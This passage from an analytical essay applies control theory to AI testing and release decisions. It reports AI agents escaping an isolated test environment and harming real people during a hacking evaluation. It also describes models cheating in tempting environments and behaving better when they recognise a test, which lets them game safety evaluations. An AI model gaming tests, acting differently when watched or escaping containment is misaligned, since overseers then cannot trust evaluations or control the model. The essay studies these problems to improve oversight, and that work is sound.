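An AI developer can learn a great deal about a model before anyone outside the company has used it, whereas the tank operator learns nothing about the valve's gain while the valve is shut. The developer can test the model on thousands of simulated tasks and study the computations inside it, which is called interpretability. Control and learning conflict less here than in the tank because the developer can often get the information without taking the action that would cause the harm.

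Amodei's case for slowing down rests on this possibility. He thinks the pause some researchers called for in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying them to prevent such behavior would have been like learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He believes current models are so informative that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

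In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, information arrives as time passes, while in Gans's it arrives through use. Amodei describes another source, which is research on an AI model that already exists. If he is right, the value of a pause depends on what researchers can learn from the AI models available at the time, so a pause can be wasteful at one date and valuable a few years later. Research on an unreleased model is better suited to questions about its dispositions than to questions about its effects on schools or wages. A developer might therefore have good reason to hold a model back for testing and then, once it passes, to release it sooner than caution alone would suggest.

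Closed tests can also affect the outside world. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that agents had acted against real people during one of its evaluations of hacking ability, in ways their task did not require. Internet access allowed the agents to do harm, and AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that they had this access because a real attacker would have it.

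AISI paused its riskiest evaluations. By October it had tightened controls on internet access, begun to monitor evaluations as they run, and reconsidered how it designs them. It then resumed most of its testing. Constantin reports that in September OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from an isolated test environment. Amodei acknowledges similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic.

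Evaluators can make such tests safer by isolating the agent more completely, but then they may learn less about what it would do outside. They also have to decide how strong the isolation must be without yet knowing what the agent can do, which is part of what they are running the test to learn.

### When each model replaces the last

The tank operator's estimate improves throughout her shift because the valve stays the same. But AI developers replace their models every few months, and the new model may have different dispositions. OpenAI says lessons from earlier models and training methods are useful but not definitive for later ones.

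The nearest case in control theory is a gain that drifts. Suppose the tests of a single model give an estimate of some disposition with a variance of 0.25, and each new model differs from the last by a random amount with a variance of 0.5. Evidence from earlier models can lower the variance of the estimate only to about 0.18, however many generations the developer tests, because at that point each new model adds as much uncertainty as its tests remove. If the developer ran twice as many tests on each model, the variance would settle at about 0.10.

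In this sketch, slower replacement helps because it allows more testing per model. The sketch also assumes that all changes between models are about the same size, and real ones can be abrupt. In November 2026, a contributor to the forum LessWrong tested two successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable in an environment designed to tempt models into cheating. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reports how often they cheated with and without a line at the start stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior:

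| | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Telling the older version about the test made almost no difference. Four days before this result, peralice had written that models tend to keep cheating even when the test is obvious, and a minor new version broke that pattern. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative, but a drop from 34 to 7 percent is probably not just noise.

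### Disagreement about what the evidence means

A Bayesian dual controller starts from a prior, and people who study AI have very different priors. Quartz cites a 2022 survey of AI experts whose median estimate of the chance of existential disaster was 10 percent. A release might bring a benefit of 10 if it went well and a loss of 1,000 if it went badly. Someone who puts the chance of failure at one in a thousand would expect to gain about 9, while someone who puts it at one in ten would expect to lose 91, so the two could apply the same theory perfectly and reach opposite decisions.

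Two tank operators with different priors would soon agree, because both accept that the level moves by b·u plus noise and so interpret each reading the same way. No such equation exists for AI. An optimist may count two years of good behavior as strong evidence that training works, while Yudkowsky and Soares would expect about the same behavior whether or not it works. They disagree with OpenAI about what each hypothesis predicts as well as how likely it is, so more data of the same kind will not make the two sides agree.

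Worst-case design doesn't need a prior, but it still needs a bounded set of models. If the set includes an AI that behaves perfectly until it can no longer be stopped, the only safe policy is never to build an AI that capable. If the set excludes it, the guarantee doesn't cover the case that worries people most. The designer's choice of set therefore settles the main question, which is whether to treat such an AI as possible.

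Developers can still look for experiments where the two sides predict different results. For example, they could train a small model to hide a goal and then check whether interpretability methods find it. A success would not prove that the methods work on a more capable model, but both sides could agree beforehand on what a failure would mean.

### When the system recognizes a test

A model may behave differently when it classifies its situation as a test, much as firms and households may respond differently to a policy they recognize as an experiment. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested.

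Evaluation awareness is now common. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety report released with the model in November 2026, also records more signs of such awareness than before. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

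A model's awareness that it is being tested doesn't always change its behavior, and when it does, the change can go in either direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable situations during real use. All six did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often described the test's purpose incorrectly.

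Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling the agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose of the test raised its success rate substantially, and telling it an incorrect purpose lowered it. A model that believes a test measures persistence might ignore a warning that it would heed in ordinary work. In peralice's experiment, by contrast, Fable 5.2 behaved better when the prompt mentioned a benchmark. Evaluators therefore can't correct for a model's awareness of being tested by assuming that its real behavior is always worse than its test behavior, or always better.

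More testing doesn't remove an error of this kind. Suppose a model cheats 7 percent of the time when it recognizes a test and 34 percent of the time otherwise, and it recognizes nine tests out of ten. Its average rate in tests would be 9.7 percent. After 100 tests, the evaluators would have a rough estimate of that average. After 100,000, the variance of their belief would be almost zero, but the model would still cheat 34 percent of the time in unwatched work.

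The evaluators could find the error by comparing test results with behavior in real use, and OpenAI has begun to track the difference between them. But the evaluators can collect data on real use only after people start using the model.
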